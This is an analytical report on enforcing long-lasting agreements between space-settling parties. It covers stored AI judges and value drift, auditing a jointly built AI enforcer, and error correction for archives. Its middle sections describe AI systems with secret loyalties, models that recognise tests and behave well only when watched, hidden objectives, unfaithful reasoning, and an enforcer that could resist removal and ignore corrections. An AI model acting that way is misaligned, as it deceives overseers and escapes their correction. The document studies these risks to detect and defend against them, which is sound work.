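Written texts preserve little of what their authors thought. In Forethought's lock-in paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Bible, which does not contain enough detail to show what its authors would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology. They suggest storing whole minds instead. These could be digital copies of human brains, if these become possible, or AI systems that have discussed difficult cases at length with the founders.

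When an unclear case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the judge, gives it the facts and asks for a verdict. Events since the founding cannot have changed this copy's values, because it has not experienced them. But the briefing on the case might still influence it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore propose starting many copies and giving each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in different orders. The copies can also advise on how to brief further copies, and then compare their conclusions.

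Suppose a settlement wants to run a new kind of mind that shows signs of distress, and its engineers claim that the signs mean nothing. Six copies of the judge hear the engineers first, and six others start with recordings of the minds. If eleven of the twelve call the practice torture, the order probably made little difference. If the first six permit it and the others forbid it, the verdict depends on the order of the briefing, which the judges themselves would consider irrelevant.

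That kind of dependence is one of the paper's three signs of value drift. The second is that any sensible listener would see that the new verdict contradicts values the original judge stated clearly. The third is that a less informed copy of the judge, after hearing a short but accurate summary of the new verdict or the reasoning behind it, is confident that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken. The institution could have AI systems search for summaries that would provoke such an objection.

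This last test can misclassify learning as drift. Suppose people who believed that animals feel nothing stored a judge. A copy that studied modern biology might extend the torture ban to animals, while an uninformed copy might reject the extension as absurd. The informed copy is applying the founders' goal correctly if they wanted to prevent suffering wherever it occurs, but it has drifted if they wanted to protect only humans. The paper accepts that the difference between drift and a proper response to new facts depends on the original goal. Testing the judges therefore cannot show whether one has drifted if the founders never decided which goal they meant.

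Using more copies reduces only random error. If each of eleven copies had an independent 10% chance of a wrong verdict, a majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. But the copies come from the same original, so any misunderstanding it had could mislead all of them, whatever order they heard the arguments in. The parties could reduce this risk by storing judges with different origins, though each party might want judges that favour its side. At Badajoz, for example, Charles had instructed his deputies to settle their views beforehand so that they could "all speak with one mouth".

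If the copies cannot resolve their disagreement, Forethought's fallback is to choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it is not the best. A very cautious institution could also keep its judges away from the arguments that caused the disagreement, or stop all philosophical inquiry. Either measure could preserve a value system that reflection would have shown to be incoherent.

For the torture ban, the cautious choice is to leave the disputed minds switched off. The loss is small if the parties have other uses for the machines. But if Andy thinks these minds would be the best form of hedonium, he may regard a permanent ban as a disaster. So the parties would have to agree on the fallback for each clause before departure.

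The judges might have interests. Repeatedly starting and stopping human minds would raise severe ethical problems, according to the paper, and the same might be true of some AI minds. The founders would need to establish that repeatedly starting and stopping a judge does not harm it before relying on it to enforce a ban on torture.

### Central and local readings

An institution with a complicated goal has good reasons to use one central interpreter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that the interpreter can put great effort into each ruling, and that everyone can follow the same answer when a case is unclear. Local systems are also easier to supervise, because a supervisor only has to check that they can roughly predict the interpreter's rulings and aim to follow them, not that they fully share a complicated set of values. They can refer unfamiliar cases to the interpreter.

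The paper recommends a central interpreter only where communication allows it. Between galaxies, a ruling would arrive millions of years late, if at all.

Each settlement therefore needs its own copy of the judge. Identical copies running on reliable computers will give the same verdict if they receive the same briefing, but in practice the briefings would differ. One settlement might first meet a new kind of mind as a victim of abuse, while another first meets it as software that has damaged its power supply. Their judges might classify it differently, and each ruling could become a precedent for the next case.

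Small disagreements could add up. Suppose two settlements face the same series of new questions and have a 1% chance of disagreeing on each one. The chance that they still agree on everything is 37% after 100 questions and less than 1% after 500. If earlier rulings influence later ones, the settlements could diverge faster.

The settlements could slow this drift in interpretation by starting every case from the original judge and withholding local precedents. Mistakes would not build on one another, but two similar cases in the same settlement might get different rulings. Settlements within the Local Group could also exchange rulings and adopt a common reading once everyone had replied. Local rulings would stay in force until then. Distant regions might reconcile only a few questions this way before they lose contact.

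Perfect agreement matters more for clauses about boundaries than for clauses about torture. If judges in different galaxies define a boundary differently, two parties may claim the same galaxy, whereas slightly different definitions of torture need not cause a conflict. Boundaries should therefore follow the signed catalogue, while local judges decide questions about minds and suffering.

### Who decides what the text leaves out

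Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what each party must do in every possible future. The parties may fail to foresee an event, find it too hard to describe, or know that no court could verify whether it happened. Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the theory of such contracts in papers including *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) and *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). They emphasized residual control rights, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The owner of a machine normally has these rights over it, and so can use it in any way the contract does not forbid.

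These rights affect what people do before any gap appears. Suppose Earl could spend 4 units on research that would later make his copies in Andromeda worth 6 more to him. The agreement does not require Andy to install the improvement. If Andy controls the machines, he can refuse unless Earl gives him half of the gain. Earl would then spend 4 to gain 3, so he would not do the research, and the net gain of 2 would be lost. If Earl had the right to decide, he would keep the whole 6 and do the research.

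Giving Earl that right could discourage Andy from making improvements. In Hart and Moore's 1990 model, control of an asset should tend to go to the party whose investment matters more. A stored judge could do better than giving control to either of them if it could verify who had paid for an improvement and award the gain to that party. Bargaining over the use of the machines would then no longer discourage either party from investing.

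In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that parties may not need to describe future events in advance if they can foresee how much those events might be worth to them. The contract can set up a procedure for reporting the details later that gives the parties a reason to be truthful. Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that such procedures can lose their value in a complex world if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate.

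An enforcer might be able to hold the parties to the procedure, which would weaken this reply. But Maskin and Tirole's argument still requires the parties to foresee the possible payoffs, and an ontological change could prevent even that. Earl cannot estimate what a future arrangement would be worth to him if he does not yet know what would count as a copy of himself.

When a text does not assign the right to decide, the occupier benefits. In the dispute over the Moluccas, Spain's fallback argument was that if the treaty did not cover the case, the islands should stay with their occupier, which Spain claimed to be. In Andromeda, the same rule would favour Andy in every unforeseen case, because he controls the machines. The parties could accept that rule for most matters and list exceptions for the local judge to decide, such as the treatment of minds and the machines promised to Earl. They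 would also have to limit the judge to applying the existing text, so that the judge could not amend the agreement.

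## Checking a jointly built enforcer before launch

Clear wording protects Earl and Andy only if the enforcer follows it. Each might fear that the other's engineers have secretly built it to favor their own side. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says an AI model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. The loyalty can be narrow, with one trigger and one fixed action, or broad, with the model judging when and how to help.

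*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that people can already train secret loyalties into openly available models in ways that external tests fail to detect. The paper also mentions a commercial model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this may not have been deliberate.

*AI Integrity* (2026) lists who might tamper with a model. States have the most skill and money, and can break into networks, recruit insiders or corrupt suppliers. The parties to a value-sharing agreement would probably be at least as capable. The list also includes AI systems with aims of their own and direct access to the machines that train new models. If AI systems help to build the enforcer, Earl and Andy have to check that it is not loyal to one of those systems.

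The parties have to check the enforcer before departure because, once in power, a disloyal one could resist removal and ignore corrections sent from Earth. Even a perfect inspection would cover the enforcer only as it was at launch, before it had learned anything at its destination.

| Step | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a specification | The parties want the same conduct in the cases they considered | Cases that nobody considered |
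| Build from parts both sides can inspect | The machine has no hidden part of a kind inspectors can find | What its software will do |
| Test behaviour | The enforcer behaves well in situations like the tests | What it does when it knows the situation is real |
| Examine internals | Examiners found no loyalty of a kind they can recognise | Loyalties they cannot recognise |
| Match the launched copy to the tested one | Nobody swapped the enforcer after the tests | Whether the tested copy was loyal |

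### Agreeing on what counts as a pass

The specification has to include the standard of proof as well as the treaty's terms. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) sets out two requirements for arms inspections that would also suit an enforcer. Completeness means that a genuine item should pass with high probability, and soundness means that a false one should fail with high probability, even if its owner tries to deceive the inspectors.

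A check would be dangerous if it passed bad enforcers or often failed good ones. If Andy came to regret the deal, he could use a false alarm as an excuse to leave. The parties should therefore set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. They might agree on the right answers to 10,000 sample disputes and on how many errors to tolerate. Each could also keep some test cases secret, so the builders could not train the enforcer on the answers.

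### Parts and instruments both sides can trust

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. The country that owns a warhead, known as the host, will not reveal its design, and the inspectors will not take the host's word that a sealed container holds a warhead. Any instrument they use has to satisfy both sides. The host checks that the instrument leaks no secrets, and the inspectors check that it works as designed and that nobody has tampered with it. Glaser and colleagues call the host's check certification and the inspectors' check authentication.

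Checking equipment can give the host a chance to tamper with it. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it with an inspector present, and stored it between uses, as *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes.

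An information barrier is a device that makes a detailed measurement but displays only a yes or no. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes one that the two countries designed together, with each building a prototype. A detector records the energies of gamma rays coming from a sealed container, and software compares them with those of the declared material. The device shows a green or red light and then deletes the data. Inspectors can ask the host to swap any module for a spare, then take the original away to examine. In a 2009 exercise with a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt, both prototypes worked, but the inspectors did not authenticate the host's equipment.

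Earl and Andy could use such a device to run their secret test cases. Earl's hardest cases might reveal where he thinks he is vulnerable. A jointly built device could test the enforcer on them, show whether it passed, and erase everything else.

Both sides would still have to trust the device's electronics, which are very hard to authenticate, as Glaser told Davinroy in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) used no digital chips, because nobody can confirm that a chip with millions of transistors contains nothing undeclared. They built their device from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 carry the raw signal that might reveal a secret. In tests, the device distinguished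 highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead, from depleted uranium. Kowitt and colleagues accept that someone could still substitute a bad part during manufacture or shipping, and they did not address how to authenticate the detector or its power supply.

An AI enforcer would need advanced chips, since it could not run on 500 parts, and inspectors cannot fully check such chips today. Earl and Andy could instead each make a set of chips, run every computation on both sets, and let the enforcer act only when the results matched. A hidden circuit in Andy's chips could then block the enforcer, but it could not make the enforcer act for Andy unless Earl's chips had the same fault. If a third maker supplied another set and the enforcer followed the majority, no single maker could block it, but two could collude to control it.

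### What a proof about code can show

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tries. seL4 is a good measure of what people have achieved so far. It is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls how other programs use a computer's memory and hardware.

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the 8,700 lines of C code in the seL4 operating system kernel do what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and a computer checked every step. It took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. The team had to assume that the hardware, a small amount of low-level code and the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler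 on some processors, and proved that the kernel can stop one program from altering or reading another's data without permission. These results still depend on the hardware behaving as expected.

An enforcer's loyalty would be much harder to prove than the correctness of the code that runs it. A trained AI's behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. The code mostly multiplies and adds these numbers. The same code could run a loyal enforcer or a disloyal one, so even a proof that the code is flawless wouldn't show that the enforcer is loyal.

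A proof of loyalty would have to cover the weights too, and would need a mathematical definition of loyal conduct. Nobody has a definition of "no torture" that a proof could use, let alone one that would still work if new kinds of mind were discovered. Researchers can prove limited facts about some trained networks, such as that small changes to a particular picture will not change how the network labels it, but they are far from being able to prove that an enforcer will never favour Andy.

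Proofs could still limit what a disloyal enforcer can do. A verified kernel could release weapons only on an order signed by two separately trained models, or stop any program from overwriting the stored treaty. The two-signature rule would prevent a disloyal model from firing weapons alone, but the model might still mislead the other model or the people who rely on it.

### Testing behaviour

The direct way to test an enforcer is to simulate situations it may face and see what it does. Forethought's lock-in paper suggests concentrating on high-stakes cases, such as a crisis in which the system plays a pivotal part. Testers at least as capable as the system should notice any flaw in the simulation that would let it recognise a test, and should understand why an action would be harmful. If the enforcer is meant to be more capable than anything before it, no such testers exist. For these systems,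 the paper suggests making improvements in small steps and having several slightly weaker testers use more computing power to check each new version.

A long record of good behaviour is evidence only that an enforcer rarely breaks the rules in situations like those tested. If it breaks them in a fraction p of such situations, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After a million tests without a breach, Earl could therefore be 95% confident that the breach rate in such situations is below about three in a million.

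A disloyal enforcer could behave well in every test and cheat only when it was sure that the situation was real. For instance, centuries of events in Andromeda might take too much computation to simulate, so the enforcer could easily tell that they were real. Forethought's lock-in paper suggests supervising a system whenever it faces something that testers could not have produced. Doing this in Andromeda would require another trusted system there.

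Present models already show some ability to recognise tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers trained models to reason, before acting, about a set of rules against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

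However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely. In one training run, the rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6%. The real reduction in covert actions may therefore be smaller than the measured one. The true rate of awareness could also be higher than 20.6%, since awareness doesn't always appear in the written reasoning.

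Testers may be able to counter this by changing what a model believes. In *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently under evaluation, then altered its internal activity so that it acted during tests as it would in real use. They knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour, but Earl and Andy would not know whether there was anything to find.

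### Examining internals

Researchers have practised searching for hidden aims by planting one in a model and challenging others to find it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring systems used to train AI. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

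The exercise was small, but it suggests that each party should insist on seeing everything that went into the enforcer. Training data is especially important because tampering with it is one way to plant a secret loyalty, as Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) points out.

A larger trial gave less encouraging results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of an openly available model. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which produced 56 models, and taught all of them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

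| Audit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation alone, all models | 35.5% |
| Conversation and the best additional tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average over all tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% |
| Average over all tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The best tools used another AI to generate many varied prompts for the model. Tools for examining a model's internals helped with some models, but on average they slightly reduced the investigator's success with the models most thoroughly trained not to confess. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to admit to faults they did not have. In a treaty inspection, a false confession could wreck a sound agreement.

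The investigator was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. But a powerful enforcer might hide a loyalty better than these models did. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training.

Suppose Earl thinks there is a 10% chance that the enforcer is secretly loyal to Andy. Suppose also that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would detect such a loyalty 58% of the time, a clean result would lower his estimate to about 4.5%. If the audit would detect it only 22.2% of the time, a clean result would lower his estimate to about 8%. Repeating the audit would help less than these figures suggest, because it would tend to miss the same things each time.

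Unlike most auditors, Earl and Andy would know whose names to look for. They could give the enforcer pairs of disputes that differed only in whether Earl or Andy had broken the rules, and compare its verdicts and internal activity. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends looking for signs that a particular actor has special influence over a model's behavior. It warns that such influence may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about that actor, and that a loyalty with a narrow trigger may leave little trace.

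Inspectors could also read the enforcer's reasoning if it writes out its thoughts before acting, as many current models do. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called this a new but fragile opportunity. It is fragile because changes in how developers train models could make the reasoning less informative.

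The written reasoning of AI models already omits some of what influences their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic put hints about the answers in test questions. When the hints influenced the answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A disloyal thought in an enforcer's written reasoning would be a serious warning, but finding none would be weak evidence of loyalty.

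### Launching the copy that passed

After the tests, the parties have to make sure nobody replaces the enforcer before launch. For software, they can use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, changing even one digit of the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same fingerprint. Earl and Andy could record the tested enforcer's fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy on the probe.

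Andy might worry that Earl knows a secret weakness in the hash function. They could each choose a hash function and require both fingerprints to match, so that a forger would have to defeat both functions. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines hash functions for a similar purpose, to let rival states commit to records of their warheads without revealing them.

Even if the enforcer's fingerprint matches, someone could have tampered with the computer that runs it. Suppose future inspectors can examine a computer completely, but only by destroying it. The parties could build 100 and let inspectors destroy 50 at random. If Andy had tampered with five, there would be about a 3% chance that inspectors picked none of them. But if he had tampered with only one, they would miss it half the time, and one compromised enforcer could be enough to found a line of settlements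 outside the agreement.

Zero-knowledge checks could help if Andy wanted to keep some hardware secret, such as the design of the ship carrying the enforcer. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. A host wants to show that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. He prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. The inspector chooses nine pairs and counts their marbles, and the host empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth. If both buckets now hold 5,080 marbles, the bags were equal, but the inspector can't tell how many of the 5,080 came from a bag. If the host had made one pair unequal, the inspector would have a nine-in-ten chance of counting it.

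*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), also by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, applied the idea to warheads. Neutrons passing through a warhead produce an image, much as X-rays do. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of a genuine warhead's image. If the inspected item is genuine, its image and the negative add up to a uniform count that reveals nothing about the design.

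A cheating host could prepare a negative of a fake, but the inspector chooses which set of detectors to use with which item. With one genuine warhead and one fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspector pairs each item with its own negative and the host escapes detection. The chance of escaping five rounds in a row is 1 in 32. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on hidden blocks of steel and aluminium. Their detectors record neutrons as visible bubbles and contain no electronics to tamper with. The researchers could confirm when two arrangements matched and detect significant differences.

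Philippe and colleagues also calculated the risk when measurements can be wrong. Suppose nine of ten items are fakes, and each mismatch has a 10% chance of going unnoticed. The host escapes detection with probability 1/10 + 0.1 × 9/10 = 0.19. Repeating the whole inspection once, independently, would lower this to about 0.04.

*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, points out that the method shows only that items match a reference, which could itself be an empty container. The inspectors therefore need some other reason to trust the reference, such as having picked it at random from missiles on active duty. Earl and Andy have no similar way to get an enforcer they already know is loyal. If their tests missed a secret loyalty, every copy that matched the tested enforcer would share it.

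The host also takes a risk, because a failed test reveals part of the secret image. Glaser sees this as a deterrent to cheating, but Marleau and colleagues note that an honest host could lose secrets the same way if someone positioned the warhead slightly wrong.

Even a sound procedure depends on people keeping track of the enforcer between the last test and launch. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain rehearsed dismantling a warhead, with some participants playing the host and others the inspectors. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confusion and friction soon developed, and that the exercise showed how easily participants could lose confidence in the process. Earl and Andy should agree in advance what to do if a seal breaks or a camera fails, such as repeating all the tests or starting again with a fresh copy. Otherwise, they might have to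 decide just before launch, when each has most reason to suspect the other.

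## Protecting stored goals from physical errors

Once an enforcer has passed inspection, the stored copy of its goals has to stay the same for billions of years, but every physical record decays. Computers already correct such decay using well-established mathematics, most of which assumes that errors strike different copies independently.

### Repairing copies by majority vote

A computer stores information as bits, each either 0 or 1. A hard drive records a bit as the direction of magnetism in a tiny patch of its disk, and flash memory records it as trapped electric charge. Heat can reverse the magnetism, the charge leaks away, and a cosmic ray can flip a bit. The hardware also wears out. A settlement could keep copying its data to new hardware instead of relying on one medium to last a billion years, but it would need power and working factories throughout.

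Suppose the settlement keeps N copies of each bit, where N is odd. Once a year a computer compares them and resets them all to the majority value. If each copy independently has a probability p of being wrong at that moment, the chance that the majority is wrong is

Σ C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N − j), summed from j = (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of N. When p is tiny, nearly all of this comes from the first term, in which a bare majority is wrong.

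An archive of 10^15 bits can hold about 60 AI models with a trillion 16-bit weights each. If the archive lasts ten billion years, the computer takes 10^25 votes. In this example, p is one in a billion.

| Copies of each bit | Chance that one vote goes wrong | Expected errors after ten billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-9 | about half of all the bits |
| 3 | 3 × 10^-18 | 30 million |
| 5 | 10^-26 | 0.1 |
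| 7 | 3.5 × 10^-35 | 3.5 in ten billion |

Majority voting cannot correct errors in a single copy. Each bit flips about ten times on average, and the archive ends up as noise. Starting from three copies, each additional pair reduces the expected number of errors by a factor of about 300 million.

Regular repair matters as much as the number of copies. If the computer compared the copies once a century instead of once a year, each copy would be about 100 times more likely to be wrong at each vote. Even with one-hundredth as many votes, five copies would leave about 1,000 errors instead of 0.1.

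The number of copies needed also depends on the number of settlements. Seven copies are ample for one archive, but if each of the 2 × 10^21 nightwatchmen in the earlier example kept a seven-copy archive, they would accumulate about 700 billion errors in total. Nine copies per archive would reduce this to about 2,500 errors. With eleven, the chance of even one error across all the archives would be about nine in a million.

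### Getting more protection from less storage

An error-correcting code adds extra bits that each check a combination of data bits. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) suggests using the Golay code on spacecraft that build copies of themselves. One version stores 12 bits of data in a block of 23. Such a block can contain three or fewer errors in exactly 2,048 ways, and the checks on the 11 extra bits have exactly 2,048 possible results. Each result therefore identifies one such pattern of errors, which a computer can reverse.

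Storing seven copies of each bit can also correct any three errors among those copies, but it turns 12 bits into 84. The Golay code uses less than a third of that storage, and with it the expected number of faulty blocks in the archive above would be seven billionths after ten billion years.

Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem of 1948 shows that a medium's error rate determines the minimum redundancy needed to store data reliably. With any redundancy above that minimum, engineers can make the chance of an error as small as they like by encoding the data in longer blocks, whereas with plain copies they would have to keep adding more copies. For an error rate of one in a billion, the minimum is only about three extra bits per hundred million.

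Long blocks help because their error rates are more predictable. A block of ten trillion bits will contain about 10,000 errors, give or take a few hundred, so a code that can correct 11,000 will almost never fail. The theorem does not provide a way to construct such codes, but Forethought's lock-in paper notes that the best ones today come close to the theoretical limit.

### Protecting the computation

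The computers that compare copies and run the enforcer also make mistakes, and one wrong step can spoil every later one. In 1952 John von Neumann described a remedy in which the computer performs each step several times on separate hardware and passes the most common result to the next step. Nicholas Pippenger reviewed later developments in 1990.

The chance of a wrong result falls exponentially with the amount of hardware. According to Forethought's paper, the hardware needed per operation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, w, and the total work grows as w log(w). Running 10^40 operations as reliably as 10^20 would take about twice as much hardware per operation.

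This works only if the components that do the voting are reliable enough. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) notes that von Neumann's scheme fails above a certain rate of component failure. Suppose each voter takes three inputs, and 1% of the inputs are wrong at the start. If each voter fails one time in a thousand, the error rate falls to about 0.1% and stays there. If each voter fails one time in five, the error rate rises with each round of voting, to 20%, then 26%, then 30%, and approaches 50%, which is no better than chance. For three-way votes, each voter's failure rate must be below one in six.

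The same paper simulates a network that copies itself and protects it with redundancy, storing each bit several times and reading the majority value. At one level of noise, it puts the chance of any failure during a run of about 1.7 million steps at no more than six in ten million. This bound applies to a mathematical model, not a physical machine.

### Losing whole sites

No code can recover data from a computer that a meteorite has destroyed, so a settlement also has to keep copies at several sites. Suppose each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction each year, and surviving sites can replace a lost copy before the next year begins. An archive with three sites would have a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all in any given year, but only about a 37% chance of lasting a billion years. More sites would delay the loss, but any fixed number eventually fails because the yearly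 risk never falls.

A slowly growing number of sites can avoid this fate, as Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, showed. If each copy has a probability μ of destruction in each period, and there are N(t) copies in period t, the chance of surviving for ever is the product

P = (1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

This product is greater than zero if every factor is greater than zero and the risks μ^N(t) have a finite sum. The sum is finite if N(t) grows as log_a(t), with a between 1 and 1/μ, because the risk in period t then falls as 1/t^b, where b = ln(1/μ)/ln(a) is greater than 1.

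If μ is one in a thousand, a can be 100, so the settlement could start with three copies and add another each time the archive becomes 100 times older.

| Age of the archive | Copies | Chance of losing them all in this period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 years | 3 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 to 10,000 years | 4 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 to a million years | 5 | 1 in a billion |
| A million to 100 million years | 6 | 1 in 10 billion |

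The total risk across all periods is about one in nine million, however far the table continues. After ten billion years, the settlement would need only eight copies.

The same reasoning applies to any danger that shrinks fast enough. In an example from *Survival Strategies* (2008), the danger falls by 40% every year. Surviving for ever is then as likely as surviving two and a half years at the original level of danger. If the chance of surviving the first year is 99%, the chance of surviving for ever is about 97.5%.

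A settlement can't keep adding copies forever, because cosmic expansion limits how much matter it can reach. But the schedule in the table would require only 53 copies after 10^100 years. Sandberg and Armstrong think a more serious limit is that matter may eventually become too unstable to store information.

The settlement also has to decide how far apart to put the copies. Sites around one star could replace a lost copy within days, but a single disaster might destroy them all. Copies around stars 10 light-years apart would be safer from such a disaster, but replacing one would take 20 years, 10 for news of the loss to arrive and 10 for the replacement to come back. A replacement from Andromeda would take five million years. Keeping several copies at home and a few at neighbouring stars would be sensible. Once a bound group has lost contact with the rest of the universe, it can restore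 data only from copies it already holds.

### When copies fail together

All these calculations multiply small probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many copies at once, can make the results meaningless. If five sites each have a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of failure and fail independently, the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in 10^15. If there is also a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a fault that destroys every site, the true risk is a billion times higher, and using a hundred sites would barely reduce it.

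Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to dominate in practice, and point out that nothing can survive forever if a shared risk never falls towards zero. A risk shared by only some of the copies is much less serious. If four of eight copies always share the same fate and the other four fail independently, the eight are as safe as five fully independent copies.

Kotla, Alvisi and Dahlin list threats to data that has to last for decades, including software bugs, malicious software, administrators' mistakes, the collapse of organisations, disloyal insiders and regional disasters. They warn that even normally negligible threats need attention over such periods. Keeping copies far apart protects against a regional disaster, but not against a bug in software that every site runs or a defective batch of memory from a supplier that every site uses.

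The parties could reduce these risks by using separately designed hardware and software at different sites. Mixing designs is safer for archives than for enforcers, because each new enforcer design could introduce a dangerous flaw. A faulty storage design spoils only the copies that use it, and the settlement can restore those from the others.

All the copies depend on the repair system, so a faulty repair program could reset five correct copies to the wrong value. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest having several independent repair systems, whose number would also grow with the logarithm of time, and a further system to replace any that go wrong. A settlement could also repair one site at a time and keep some copies that no repair program could overwrite until people or other machines had checked the result.

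Deliberate attack is harder to guard against than random error because attackers choose which copies to alter. Anyone who could write to three of five copies could change the treaty, and the next repair would then erase the two genuine copies. So neither Earl nor Andy should control a majority of the copies.

The parties could also use the fingerprints that inspectors compared before launch. A fingerprint is only a few hundred bits long, so they could store it in far more places than they could store the archive. Anyone could then use it to identify a genuine copy of the archive, even if forgeries outnumbered genuine copies. An attacker would have to destroy every genuine copy, corrupt most records of the fingerprint, or create a forgery with the same fingerprint.

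Each extra copy also gives a thief another chance to steal the enforcer and study it for weaknesses. Sandberg and Armstrong add that a large collection of backups might become a target for terrorists.

### Errors in self-replicating probes

Enforcers may travel to most settlements on self-replicating probes, in which case manufacturing errors could be as dangerous as data errors. Kowald (2015) argued in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?* that manufacturing errors could explain why nobody has found alien probes in the Solar System. A factory that makes slightly inaccurate parts will build a slightly worse factory, which will build a worse one still. This can happen even if the blueprint in the computer never changes.

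The argument draws on research into ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. If ribosomes are not accurate enough, each generation makes more errors than the last until the cell can no longer produce proteins. Above a critical level of accuracy, where living cells normally operate, the error rate stabilizes instead.

Kowald illustrated the danger for probes with a toy model in which each generation works 5% less well than its parent. After n generations a probe has 0.95^n of its original function, and it can no longer reproduce once this falls below 10%, which happens after 45 generations. With stars 5 light-years apart, the expansion therefore stops at 225 light-years. It also slows down before then, because damaged probes take longer to build the next ones. For probes travelling at 1% of light speed, the first 100 light-years take 29,000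 years and the next 100 take another 114,000.

In reply, Ellery proposed error-correcting codes, several copies of the construction program, and control software that the probe cannot alter. These mainly prevent errors in the blueprint, whereas Kowald was concerned with errors in the parts. Ellery also calculated that 24 generations would produce 424 billion probes, enough to fill the Galaxy, but this only accounts for population growth. Travelling 100,000 light-years in hops of 5 light-years would take 20,000 generations, though longer hops would need fewer. To keep a probe above Kowald's 10% threshold over 20,000 generations, each generation could lose no more than about one part in 8,700.

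A better remedy is to keep errors in a machine's parts from being copied into its descendants. Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine keeps the blueprint separate from the machine that follows it, and copies the blueprint symbol by symbol without interpreting it. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) reports Marletto's result that complex objects can reproduce accurately only if they contain something that can be copied this faithfully, unless the design is already built into the laws of physics.

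A probe with an intact blueprint can check each new part against it instead of against the parent's worn parts. It can calibrate its instruments with something that is the same everywhere, such as the frequency of light from a particular kind of atom. If each generation adds a 5% loss but checking removes half of the loss it inherited, the total levels off at 0.05/(1 − 0.5), or 10%. The probe would have to do this work itself, since nobody nearby could help. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) similarly argues that a robust simulated organism should correct its own errors instead of relying on a protected environment.

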